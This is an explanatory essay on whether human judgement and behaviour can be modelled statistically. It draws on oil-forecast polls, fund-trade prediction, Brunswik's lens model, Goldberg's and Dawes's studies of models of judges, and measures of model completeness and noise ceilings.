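# Whether human behaviour can be modelled, and why machines can imitate people in a world they cannot model

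## What it means to model a person

A model of a person is a rule that gives a probability for each thing she might say or do in a given situation. Economists and psychologists have long built small rules of this kind, usually for one sort of choice at a time. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a much larger attempt. Their developers first train them to predict what comes next in text that people wrote. Both approaches assume that what people say, choose and do follows regularities that can be learned from examples. People respond to prices, wars, illnesses and one another, and nobody can predict much of that, so it is unclear at first why their responses should be any easier to predict.

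Oil analysts' forecasts can be easier to predict than the price of oil. Every month Reuters asks about thirty economists and analysts what Brent crude, the international benchmark, will cost on average over a given year. Their mean forecast for 2026 was $63.15 a barrel in October 2025 and $62.23 in November, according to Cyprus Mail's *Swelling supply to keep oil prices under strain in 2026* (2025). Reuters' *Oil forceast to hover near $60/bbl, as oversupply outweighs geopolitical risks* (2026) gives $61.27 for December and $62.02 for January. Somebody who knew nothing about oil could have guessed each month that the analysts would repeat their last number, and would have missed by less than a dollar every time. In January one bank's head of economics thought that "neither the events in Venezuela nor Iran should ultimately alter the big picture". But after war with Iran began, Brent passed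 $110 in October, and at the start of December analysts expected the year to average more than $90, as AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026) reported.

Repeating the previous month's poll figure would have been a poor forecast in the spring too. The figure rose month after month to $90.44 in May, so this guess would have missed by about seven dollars each time. Mukherjee reported in *Analysts dial down oil forecasts as Hormuz reopening eases supply concerns* (2026) that the figure fell to $84.50 in June, after the Strait of Hormuz reopened. The analysts were still consistent in raising their forecasts when supplies were in danger and cutting them when the danger eased. Anyone reading the same newspapers could have guessed the direction of each change, but could not have predicted the news behind it.

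*Are oil price forecasters finally right?* finds traces of two simple habits in a survey of oil forecasts: extending the recent trend, and expecting the price to drift back towards a more fundamental value. The same forecasts did worse than a random walk, which here means assuming that the price stays where it is. That comparison may be unfair to the forecasters, since they could have been sensibly allowing for a rare event that did not occur in the years studied. *Testing the efficiency of oil price forecast revisions in times of COVID-19* (2025) finds that forecasters' revisions are mostly independent of their own earlier revisions, so an upward change last month does little to predict the next one, though the revisions do respond to public data that were already out. Economists predict oil prices more accurately than futures markets or consumers do, as the World Economic Forum (2016) noted,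 but occasional large shocks still surprise them.

*Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) trained a small neural network on the holdings of 1,706 American equity funds between 1990 and 2023. For each stock in a fund, the network predicted whether the manager would buy more, sell, or hold over the next quarter. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that always predicts the manager's most common action. Predicting these trades is not the same as predicting the market. Advisor Perspectives (2026) wrote that the machines had learned much of the industry's "common playbook". Stocks in which managers' trades were hardest to predict outperformed those in which they were easiest to predict, by an annualised 4.24 percentage points over the following quarter.

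### The rule and what it leaves out

In symbols, the rule is a conditional distribution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, who study language models that stand in for survey respondents, write it as

P(y | s, x),

the probability of response y given a scenario s and a profile x of the person. For the oil analyst, s is the poll question together with that month's news, x might be her past forecasts, and y is the figure she sends in. The scenario sits to the right of the bar. A model of the analyst takes the war as given and has no duty to foresee it.

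The rule leaves out how people reach their answers, what they want, and what it is like to be them. One analyst may answer $62 because she has added up supply and demand barrel by barrel, while her colleague may answer $62 because he dislikes standing far from the consensus. If the two give the same answers in the same situations, a single rule describes both. This makes prediction easier, since one can check a rule against records of behaviour without first having a theory of the mind. But the analysts may answer differently in a situation that the records do not contain, such as a war on which no consensus has yet formed, and a rule fitted to quiet months cannot distinguish between them.

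Some researchers also try to model part of a person's psychology. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Chiron to estimate 109 psychological constructs, such as personality traits and values, from a person's writings and questionnaire answers, and to predict answers it had not seen. Its estimates have a modest average correlation of 0.39 with people's own reports, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for general-purpose models. Even an accurate trait score would only summarise how someone tends to respond, without describing the mechanism that produces the response.

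### Four different targets

"Predicting people" can mean at least four things, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

The narrowest target is one person's response on one occasion, such as what an analyst will answer in January. Even this target depends on how finely one describes the response. In *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, the economist Jonathan Reuter (2025) granted that predicting whether a manager will buy, sell or hold is a necessary step, but pointed out that it leaves open how much the manager trades and when. He also remarked that he could predict Cohen's presentation style without being able to replicate it.

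Pollsters usually want to predict the share of a group that gives each answer. This is the individual rule averaged over N people, (1/N) Σ P(y | s, xᵢ). Better predictions of individuals do not necessarily give better predictions of the group. Suppose 70 people in 100 would answer yes to a question, and a forecaster cannot tell which 70. If she guesses yes for everybody, she gets 70 individuals right but wrongly predicts a unanimous group. If she assigns 70 yeses and 30 noes at random, she gets the group's split exactly right but can expect to get only 58 individuals right.

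Language models face the same trade-off between predicting individuals and matching the population. Wang and colleagues gave several models more and more facts about each survey respondent and tracked both scores, which moved in opposite directions in 26% of the steps. In one case, on attitudes to immigration, extra facts raised a model's accuracy about individuals but pushed its share of "quite good" answers from 35% to 44%, when the true share was 31%. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for such models, most general-purpose models came closer to a population's answers when asked to state the distribution outright than when asked to answer as one member after another. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, ranked second at answering as the members and last at stating the distribution. Ye and colleagues train a single model for both abilities, but give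 each its own training objective and test. Chiron's scores for the two abilities are on different scales and can't substitute for each other. It gets about half of individual answers right, averaged over 29 domains, and predicts the direction of the effect correctly in 90.5% of comparisons from experiments held out of its training.

A long chain of actions is even harder to predict. If each of a manager's decisions could be predicted with 71% accuracy, and the errors were independent, the chance of predicting ten in a row correctly would be about 3%. The errors are surely not independent, so the true figure will differ. Each action also changes the situation in which the next one takes place, so predicting the whole chain requires knowing the effects of each action as well as how the person will respond to them.

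The last target is a life or a history: whether someone finishes school, who wins a war, what oil costs in 2026. Such outcomes depend on people's responses and on everything they respond to. Human decisions largely determine the oil price, so the line between what is predictable and what isn't does not separate people from the physical world. In September 2026, analysts' forecasts for that year's average still ranged from $77.27 to $97.60, according to Gulf Times' *Analysts raise 2026 oil forecasts on prolonged Gulf disruption* (2026), and one analyst named the size of China's oil stocks as the main unknown. Someone in China had decided how much to store, but the forecasters lacked the inputs to that person's decision and to those of thousands of others whose choices affected one another.

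### Learning the rule from examples

The usual way to model a person is supervised learning, in which a machine fits a rule to recorded pairs of input and correct output. In the work of Cohen and colleagues, the inputs are eight quarters of facts about a fund and its stocks: position sizes, past returns, clients' money coming in or going out, interest rates, and what similar funds were doing. The output is one of three labels: a sale if the number of shares falls by 1% or more, a purchase if it rises by 1% or more, and a hold otherwise.

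Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. Here the loss is essentially the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what the manager really did. If the manager sold, a prediction of 80% for a sale gives a loss of 0.22, and a prediction of 10% gives 2.30. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to lower the average loss. The expected loss is lowest when the predictions match the true probabilities. If a manager in a given situation sells six times in ten, the best prediction is a 60% chance of a sale, and a prediction of certainty would do worse.

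A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a big enough network can memorise them, so researchers also test the network on held-out data that played no part in the fitting. Cohen and colleagues cut the record into stretches of 28 quarters, trained on the first 20 and tested on the last eight, so that the network always predicted forwards in time. The 71% comes from those later quarters, but it deserves a little caution. Some funds report their holdings only twice a year, and the researchers filled missing months with the last known values. Some of the "holds" may therefore be gaps in reporting, which a network could learn to predict without learning anything about managers.

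A learner can only find rules that it can represent. These rules make up its candidate class, and realizability is the assumption that the true rule is among them. Suppose a manager sells a stock after a steep rise and also after a steep fall. A learner restricted to rules in which the chance of a sale only goes up with past returns, or only goes down, will never find her rule, however many trades it sees. It will settle on the candidate that best fits the situations that were common in the data. Missing information is a separate problem. If the manager also acts on private conversations that no database records, a true conditional distribution given the recorded facts still exists, and a learner may find it, but it will leave more uncertainty about what she will do.

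The theory of decision-making describes a person who acts repeatedly, called an agent, in terms of a policy and an environment. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action given what it has seen so far. The environment is everything outside the agent that produces what it observes and the results of its actions. A fund manager's policy turns reports and prices into trades, and her environment contains the companies, her clients and all the other managers. Other people's policies are therefore part of her environment, and one can hope to learn her policy without learning theirs.

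### When the situations change, and when the people do

A held-out test shows that a rule worked over a particular later period. The rule may still fail afterwards, in two ways that call for different remedies. The joint probability of situations X and responses Y is P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X), and either factor can change. In covariate shift, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines it in a study of models that predict students' answers, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. In concept shift, which that paper calls concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, meaning that people now respond differently to the same situation. The paper considers this perhaps the hardest change to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

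Both kinds of shift could have affected the oil analysts. If they responded to the closing of the strait by the same rule they had always applied to smaller threats to supply, the war brought covariate shift. If the war has led them to add a few dollars for Gulf risk even in quiet months, that is concept shift, and a model trained on old records will predict them wrongly. Covariate shift is harmless in principle if a model has learned the analysts' true rule, but it can cause serious errors if the model only fits their peacetime behaviour.

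In practice, it is difficult to separate changes in the situations people face from changes in how they respond. Showing that people respond differently to the same situation requires observing it twice, and a new war may have no earlier counterpart in the data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this by pairing old situations with new ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, a technique known as optimal transport, and then comparing the responses within each pair. This gives a definite answer even when the old and new situations do not overlap. The answer depends on how one measures distance between situations, and people will disagree about that for wars and recessions.

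### Hume on the uniformity of human nature

The assumption that human behaviour is regular is much older than machine learning. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume defended it in section VIII of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. He wrote that everyone acknowledges a great uniformity in human actions "in all nations and ages", and that the same motives always produce the same actions, so we can learn about the Greeks and Romans by studying the French and English. His larger aim was to settle the dispute over free will. He argued that what we call necessity in nature is only that similar events regularly occur together and that the mind learns to infer one from the other, and that both are true of human conduct. In one of his examples, a prisoner planning an escape considers the jailer's obstinacy as well as the walls, and would rather work on the stone. In another,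 a man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon can no more expect to find it there an hour later than he can expect it to fly away.

Hume thought that people with the same character and motives respond in the same way to the same circumstances. He allowed for differences of character, prejudice and opinion, for the force of custom and education, and for changes between infancy and old age. In the terms used above, his view permits any amount of covariate shift, in which manners and circumstances vary, but rules out concept shift, in which the same character, motives and circumstances would produce a different response.

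Stated this way, Hume's claim is hard to refute, perhaps too hard, because one can explain away any counterexample by supposing a hidden circumstance or rejecting the witness. When an obliging person gives a peevish answer, Hume supposes a toothache or a missed dinner. When a traveller describes a people without avarice or ambition, he says we should call the traveller a liar. He also concedes that human characters are "to a certain degree, inconstant and irregular", and compares them to the weather, which steady principles may govern even though they are not easy to discover. That may be enough for a philosopher of causation, but someone who has to predict the peevish answer needs to know about the toothache.

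Modelling a person raises two separate questions. The first is whether there is a regularity in what people say and do, and how strong it is, given only the facts a predictor could have. The second is whether that regularity will last. Hume observed that people going about their business "firmly believe" that others will carry on as they have always found them. Anyone who trains a machine on past behaviour relies on the same expectation, which some later writers think holds only while the surroundings stay as they were.

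## Predicting a judgement and predicting what it is about

Predicting an oil analyst's forecasts is a separate problem from predicting the price of oil. Psychologists have a standard way to distinguish the two, the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the middle of the twentieth century. In this model, the cues are the pieces of information available to a person making a judgement, and the criterion is the fact or later event that the judgement is about. For the analyst, the cues might be crude stocks, output and last month's price. The criterion is the future price of oil, and the judgement is the forecast she sends to Reuters. The cues are related to both the price and her forecast, but the two relations may differ.

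The psychologist Hillel Einhorn found a case in which they were quite different. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how he had expert doctors examine biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors recorded the features of each slide and then rated how severe the disease was. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had survived. The ratings were practically useless for predicting survival. A formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict it, which showed that the doctors had picked out the right cues but combined them badly.

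### Two functions of the same cues

Researchers usually write both relations as weighted sums, as Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out. If X₁ to X_k are the cues, Y_s is the person's judgement and Y_e is the criterion, then

Y_s = Σ β_s,j X_j + ε_s

Y_e = Σ β_e,j X_j + ε_e.

The weights β_s best reproduce the judgements, and the weights β_e best predict the criterion. Each ε is the difference between the actual value and the weighted sum. A modeller can estimate the analyst's weights from a record of cues and forecasts, without knowing the later oil price. The two sets of weights can also change separately. Cues may predict the criterion only in stable settings, so crude stocks might stop predicting the price while the analyst still relies on them.

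In 1964 Ledyard Tucker published an equation that connects the two sides:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²).

All five letters stand for correlations, which measure how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A correlation is 0 when there is no linear relation, 1 when the relation is perfect, and −1 when it is perfect but one quantity falls as the other rises.

- r_a, called achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the criterion, and so measures the person's accuracy.
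- R_e is the correlation between the criterion and its best weighted sum of cues. It measures how predictable the world is from those cues.
- R_s is the correlation between the judgements and their own best weighted sum. It measures how predictable the person is from the same cues.
- G, called matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the person gives the cues roughly the relative weights they deserve.
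- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is above zero if the person picks up something real that the weighted sums miss, such as a cue nobody recorded or a pattern that no weighted sum can express.

The derivation starts by rescaling the judgement and the criterion so that each has a standard deviation of 1. The weighted sum for the criterion then has a standard deviation of R_e, and its remainder has one of √(1 − R_e²). For the judgement, the corresponding values are R_s and √(1 − R_s²). A regression always leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues, so the correlation between judgement and criterion can come only from the weighted sums, which contribute G R_e R_s, and the remainders, which contribute the term with C.

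The equation is therefore true of any set of judgements, whether or not people add up cues in their heads, and we learn nothing about people from it until someone measures its terms. Researchers often call R_s "consistency", which is a little misleading, because a judge who applied a non-linear rule with perfect consistency would still have an R_s below 1. So would a judge who used a cue missing from the researchers' records. Correlations also ignore constant errors, so an analyst who always forecast exactly ten dollars too much would have perfect achievement.

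Suppose that for our analyst R_e is 0.4, R_s is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0. The model, a weighted sum of the cues, correlates at 0.8 with her forecasts, but her forecasts correlate with the price at 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.29. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so the model accounts for 64% of the variation in her forecasts, while her forecasts account for about 8% of the variation in the price. If the oil market became more erratic and R_e fell to 0.1, the correlation between her forecasts and the price would drop to 0.07. The model would still predict her forecasts as well as before, as long as she kept making them in the same way.

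The analyst's employer could also use the model of her in her place to forecast the price. The model applies her weights the same way every time, so its R_s is 1 and its correlation with the price is G R_e, or 0.36, which is higher than her 0.29. Even the best possible weighted sum of these cues would reach only 0.40.

### Consistency in noisy and predictable tasks

The algebra allows people to be predictable in an unpredictable world, but someone who faces erratic events could well respond erratically. To see what people did, Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 papers, written between 1954 and 2006, that reported the terms of the equation. The papers covered 259 task environments, each with its own cues, criterion and group of judges. On average, 19 people made 88 judgements each per environment, and the papers covered almost 320,000 judgements in total. Mean achievement was 0.55, with G at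 0.81, R_s at 0.80, R_e at 0.79 and C at 0.05.

Two correlations bear on why people might be easier to predict than events. Across the environments, R_e had a correlation of 0.08 with R_s and of −0.01 with G. (The paper's own table gives 0.02 for G, which is also close to zero.) R_s was about as high in noisy environments as in predictable ones, whereas it would have been low wherever R_e was low if people's responses were only as predictable as the events they were responding to. People also weighted the cues about as well when the criterion was noisy. Their accuracy did tend to be lower in noisy environments, as the equation implies, with a correlation of 0.40 between R_e and achievement. *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), the journal version of the paper, uses a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers and reaches the same conclusion.

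The averages of R_s and R_e are almost equal, so they do not show that people are easier to predict than the world. But the average of R_e mostly reflects how psychologists design experiments. At least 208 of the environments were laboratory tasks, in which a researcher can often choose how much noise to add to the criterion. Karelaia and Hogarth admit that treating their environments as a random sample is "patently a false assumption". The laboratory tasks are still useful for the narrower question of whether noise in the criterion makes people less consistent. In those tasks, R_e was related to neither R_s nor G.

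In 45 environments outside the laboratory, R_e and R_s had a correlation of 0.52, so people tended to be more consistent where events were more predictable. Perhaps people settle into steady habits only where those habits work. The correlation could also come from the measurements. Leaving out an important cue makes both the person and the world look less predictable than they are, while using many cues and few cases makes both look more predictable, because a regression can then fit chance patterns in the data. The published averages cannot separate these explanations. A correlation of 0.52 also leaves almost three-quarters of the variation in R_s unaccounted for, and R_s was higher on average than R_e, at 0.84 against 0.76.

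Karelaia and Hogarth compared experts with novices, allowing for differences between the two groups' tasks. The experts applied their policies more consistently but were not significantly more accurate. An expert's judgements may therefore be easier to predict than a novice's, even if they are no more accurate.

### Why a model can be more accurate than its judge

The analyst who was replaced by a model of herself was invented, but psychologists have tried the same thing with real judges. They call it bootstrapping, a word statisticians use for something else. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used judgements that Paul Meehl had gathered from 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience. Each psychologist read the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores in this study, and rated on an 11-step scale how likely each patient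 was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The hospitals' diagnoses were the standard for accuracy. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to the ratings, without using the diagnoses.

The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. To test the models on new patients, Goldberg fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles and compared model and psychologist on the rest. The model was still more accurate 72% of the time.

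Goldberg's figures also give a real example of people whose judgements are more predictable than what they are judging. A weighted sum of the scores in a patient's profile correlated at 0.77 with the typical psychologist's ratings, but the best weighted sum of the same scores correlated at only 0.46 with the diagnoses.

Goldberg used Tucker's equation to work out when the model should be more accurate. Its advantage over the judge is

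G R_e (1 − R_s) − C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²).

The first term is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from her own weighted sum, and the second is the accuracy she gains when those departures contain real knowledge. For the typical psychologist, the loss was about 0.07 and the gain about 0.05. The psychologists did know something that their models left out, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy slightly more than this knowledge increased it.

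Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient gave a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, higher than the typical model's. A model of these averages did slightly worse, at 0.33. This fits the explanation well, because boredom and distraction push different people's ratings in different directions, so averaging cancels much of the error. The model then had little error left to remove, and it still omitted whatever the psychologists knew beyond the weighted sum.

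In a 1971 study, Dawes found the same effect in university admissions. He looked at 111 graduate students whom the University of Oregon's psychology department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated how well they were doing, from outstanding down to dropping out in academic difficulty. The cues were each applicant's score on a standard entrance examination, undergraduate grades, and a rough measure of how selective the applicant's college was. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ones, and a model of the committee had one of 0.25. A regression fitted to the faculty's ratings reached 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to. The 0.19 deserves little weight, however, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year and Dawes could calculate the figure for only 23 students. With so few, the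 true correlation could easily be zero or above 0.5.

### Random weights

Dawes at first thought that the model worked by extracting a judge's sound principles from behaviour that fatigue and boredom had disturbed. A year later, Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, quoted this explanation and added: "I was wrong." He had begun to wonder whether the judge's weights mattered at all. An assistant had therefore built 10,000 models for each data set with weights chosen at random, except that every cue counted in the right direction, so that better grades always helped an applicant. Dawes also tried giving all the cues equal weight. These are the average correlations with the criterion:

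| What people judged | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
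| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to drawings of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The random weights were better than the judge's own in three of the five data sets and almost as good in a fourth. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using a weighted sum at all. People contribute by knowing which cues to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes partly kept the idea that a model distils a judge's expertise, and the ellipses data set gives it some support, since there the model of the judge was clearly better than random weights.

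His result is about predicting the criterion, and it does not show that random weights would predict the judge equally well. But the reason for the result applies to both kinds of prediction. A weighted sum changes surprisingly little when its weights are wrong. In one of Dawes's examples, the right formula gives two of four uncorrelated cues twice the weight of the other two. If someone doubles the wrong pair, the outputs of the two formulas still have a correlation of 0.80. A modeller can therefore predict a person fairly well without knowing how much weight she gives each cue, so good predictions are weak evidence that the modeller has found those weights.

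By 1979 Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of judges are more accurate than the judges themselves. The accounting researcher Robert Libby had asked 43 loan officers to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, given five financial ratios for each. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and models of the officers about 72%. Because many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, Goldberg rescaled them and reanalysed the data. He found that 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers, so the result depended on how the ratios were scaled.

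### How much of the regularity belongs to the person

A high R_s could arise for reasons that have little to do with how people think. Weighted sums closely fit almost any relationship in which increasing a given cue always moves the outcome in the same direction. In the ellipse experiment, the researchers calculated the true values by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. No weighted sum can reproduce that formula exactly, yet the equal-weight sum had a correlation of 0.97 with it. Dawes adds that errors in measuring the cues tend to make the best rule look more like a weighted sum.

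A model can therefore fit a person's judgements closely while describing her reasoning wrongly. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, stress that people behave only "as if" they were using a linear formula. They compared weighted sums with much simpler rules for choosing between two options. One such rule, "take-the-best", uses only the most predictive cue on which the options differ. The sensible rules often made the same choice, but disagreed in 8% to 30% of the cases studied. A model that follows the wrong rule will mispredict a person's choices in those cases, much as a rule fitted to an analyst's judgements in quiet months may fail in a war.

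The design of the experiments also helps make people predictable. Of the environments for which Karelaia and Hogarth could count the cues, 159 had only two or three and 97 had more. In 211 environments, the researchers gave people the values of the cues. Someone who is given only three numbers has little else to respond to, whereas an oil analyst can use any information she finds.

Some of the studies made people find or interpret the cues themselves. Among environments with more than three cues, average consistency was 0.75 in the 27 where people did this and 0.83 in the 67 where researchers supplied the values. So people were somewhat less predictable when they chose what to look at, but most of the regularity remained. They were also more accurate, with an achievement of 0.62 compared with 0.46. A higher C in such studies generally suggests that people were using information the researchers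 had missed.

Measurement error distorts all of these figures. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013), Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann tried to correct for it in 49 tasks from 31 studies. They excluded tasks in which people received feedback or had a chance to learn, since professionals seldom get reliable feedback on their judgements. The corrections allowed for unreliable judgements and unreliable criteria, among other things. Average achievement rose from 0.39 to 0.45 and G from 0.63 to 0.77. The predictability of people (R_s) rose from 0.77 to 0.85, and that of the criteria (R_e) from 0.73 to 0.81. But the corrected figure for people describes judgements with the unreliability removed. A model has to predict the answers people actually give, which vary partly because of irreducible error, so the uncorrected 0.77 is the better guide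 to how well it would do.

The corrections do not fix regressions that have too many cues for the number of cases. In the four tasks with experts in psychology, Kaufmann and colleagues found an uncorrected R_s of 0.85 and a G of only 0.17. These experts appear to be highly predictable but very inaccurate. But in three of the four tasks, which were about predicting violence, the experts had 17 to 19 cues and judged only 33 to 40 cases, according to *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016). With that many cues and so few cases, a regression would have a correlation of about 0.7 even with random guesses. This objection does not apply to Goldberg's 0.77, because he had 861 profiles and only 11 scores.

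After these deductions, it still seems that a weighted sum of recorded cues correlates with people's judgements at about 0.75 to 0.85 on average, and that this can happen where the same cues predict the criterion poorly. There is good laboratory evidence that a noisier criterion does not make people's judgements less regular, though it comes mostly from small tasks with a few cues. The field evidence is weaker, and some of it suggests that a noisier criterion does make them less regular.

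Models are also still more accurate than the people they imitate, but only slightly. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of 0.07 in correlation with the criterion, and the model was more accurate in 42 of the tasks. The gain was 0.12 for novices, 0.03 for experts, and zero in four weather-forecasting tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues had reported a gain of 0.23, but they compared a corrected model, at 0.62, with an uncorrected judge, at 0.39. The gain over the corrected judge is 0.17. Modelling the doctors who rated biopsy slides changed accuracy by only −0.01. A model of a person can remove her lapses but still repeats her mistakes about which cues matter.

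## How much of human choice is regular and how much is noise

A weighted sum of a few cues correlates at about 0.8 with people's judgements, which leaves a little over a third of the variation unexplained. Some of that remainder may follow a more complicated rule that a better model could learn, and the rest may be noise that no model could predict from the same information. The more of it is noise, the less room there is to improve on 0.8.

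### Measuring a model against the best possible one

The irreducible error is the prediction error that remains for the best possible rule using the information measured. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, use it to judge how good a model is. They define the model's completeness as

(E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_irreducible).

Each E is an average error on new data. E_naive is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random, and E_model is the error of the model under test. Completeness is the share of the possible reduction in error that the model achieves. It is 0 for a model no better than the crude rule and 1 for a model that makes only the unavoidable errors.

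Their simplest example has an outcome and two features, x₁ and x₂, each of which is either 0 or 1. All four combinations of features are equally common. The model predicts ½(x₁ + x₂), which is 0 when both features are 0, 1 when both are 1, and ½ when they differ. Suppose the outcome always matches the prediction when the features agree and is a fair coin toss when they differ. The model is then off by ½ in half of all cases, which gives an average squared error of 0.125. No model can do better, because a fair coin toss is unpredictable.

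Now suppose that when the features differ, the outcome is 1 in 90% of cases if x₁ is the one that equals 1, and in only 10% of cases if it is x₂. The model still predicts ½ for both, so its error is still 0.125. But a rule that predicted 0.9 and 0.1 would have an error of only 0.045. If the crude rule always predicts ½, its error is 0.25, and the completeness of the model is

- 0.125 / (0.25 − 0.125) = 100% when the coin is fair
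- 0.125 / (0.25 − 0.045) = 61% when it is not.

The model makes the same predictions and has the same error in both cases, so no one could have known from the error alone whether to look for a better model.

Nobody knows the best possible rule for real data, but researchers can estimate its error if the data include enough responses to the same situations. A lookup table lists every situation in the data with the average response to it. The table assumes nothing about how one situation relates to another, so it can represent any pattern. If many people have responded to every situation, the table's error on new responses comes close to the irreducible error. Fudenberg and colleagues fill the table from nine-tenths of the data, test it on the remaining tenth, and rotate until they have tested on every tenth. When they repeated this with only 70% of the data, the errors hardly changed, which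 suggests that they had enough data.

This method needs situations that recur exactly, which seldom happens outside the laboratory. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that lookup tables are unsuitable for most such data. Researchers then usually use the error of a flexible machine-learning algorithm as a stand-in for the irreducible error. If the algorithm misses patterns in the data, the economic model will look more complete than it is.

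### Lotteries, games and imaginary coins

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to three kinds of experiment. In one, 179 students in Zurich each considered 50 lotteries with two possible prizes, and gave the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each lottery. The model was cumulative prospect theory, in which people treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. In another, 471 people made up strings of eight heads and tails meant to look random, and the models predicted the eighth toss from the first seven. The best model, by the economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, assumes that people avoid long runs of the same result.

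The third experiment looked at people's first move in an unfamiliar game with three possible actions. The model assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others reason further ahead. The errors below are mean squared errors for lotteries and coins, and the share of moves the model predicts wrongly for games.

| What people did | Naive error | Model's error | Irreducible error | Completeness |
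|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valued lotteries | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Made up coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |
| Played games in which no action was always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Played games in which one action was much the best against random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

Prospect theory left a large error mostly because 63% of the naive error was irreducible, and it removed nearly all of the rest. Better predictions of these valuations would require knowing more than the prizes and their probabilities. People are imperfect at imitating a coin, but even the best possible rule based on the first seven tosses would reduce the naive error by only 0.0059, or about 2%. The coin-toss model reduces it by 0.0008, which is 14% of the possible reduction. That percentage is rough because the standard error of the model's score is 0.0007, nearly as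 large as the reduction itself.

### What the irreducible error depends on

The "irreducible" error falls when researchers measure something new, so the word is slightly misleading. Someone who knows only how many of the first seven tosses were heads can get 59% of the improvement in prediction available to someone who also knows their order. In the lottery experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues used people's answers to five of the lotteries to sort them into three groups, and then predicted their answers to the other 45. The irreducible error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, so at least about 15% of what had looked like noise came from lasting differences between people.

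*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that nobody can know whether a model has removed all the reducible error, because someone may always find new information. This is right about human behaviour in general, but for a fixed list of features, a lookup table with enough data gives a good estimate of the limit to prediction from those features.

The figure also depends on which situations the researchers choose. Completeness was 97% for games with an obvious move and 68% for harder ones, so a single percentage for "how people play games" would mean little.

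A model may also achieve high completeness just by being flexible. One that could fit any behaviour would be fully complete but explain nothing. *Theory as data compression* (2026) pairs completeness with a second measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a model can fit artificial data. A good theory should fit what people do but not much of what they might have done. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes averaging a theory's performance over the range of parameter values that are plausible under the theory, instead of using only the best-fitting values, as ordinary completeness does.

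### Noise ceilings

People answer the same question inconsistently, which limits how well any predictor can score. Researchers who measure accuracy or correlation usually call this limit the noise ceiling. One way to estimate it is to ask the same person twice. Suppose a woman answers yes to some question eight times in ten, at random. Two of her answers will match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. The model predicts her better than her own earlier answer does, because that answer is noisy too. In practice, she may remember what she said, which makes her look more consistent than she is, or she may have changed her mind for good reasons between the two tests.

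The other way is to put the same question to different people, which shows the highest accuracy possible for a predictor that does not know who is answering. In one study, 208 criminal judges independently recommended punishments for the same 16 invented cases. They unanimously recommended prison in only three. In one case the average recommendation was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15. Someone who knew only the facts of that case could not have predicted the 15 years, though someone who also knew the judge might have, if that judge was always so severe. Disagreement between the judges therefore does not show that any one of them is erratic.

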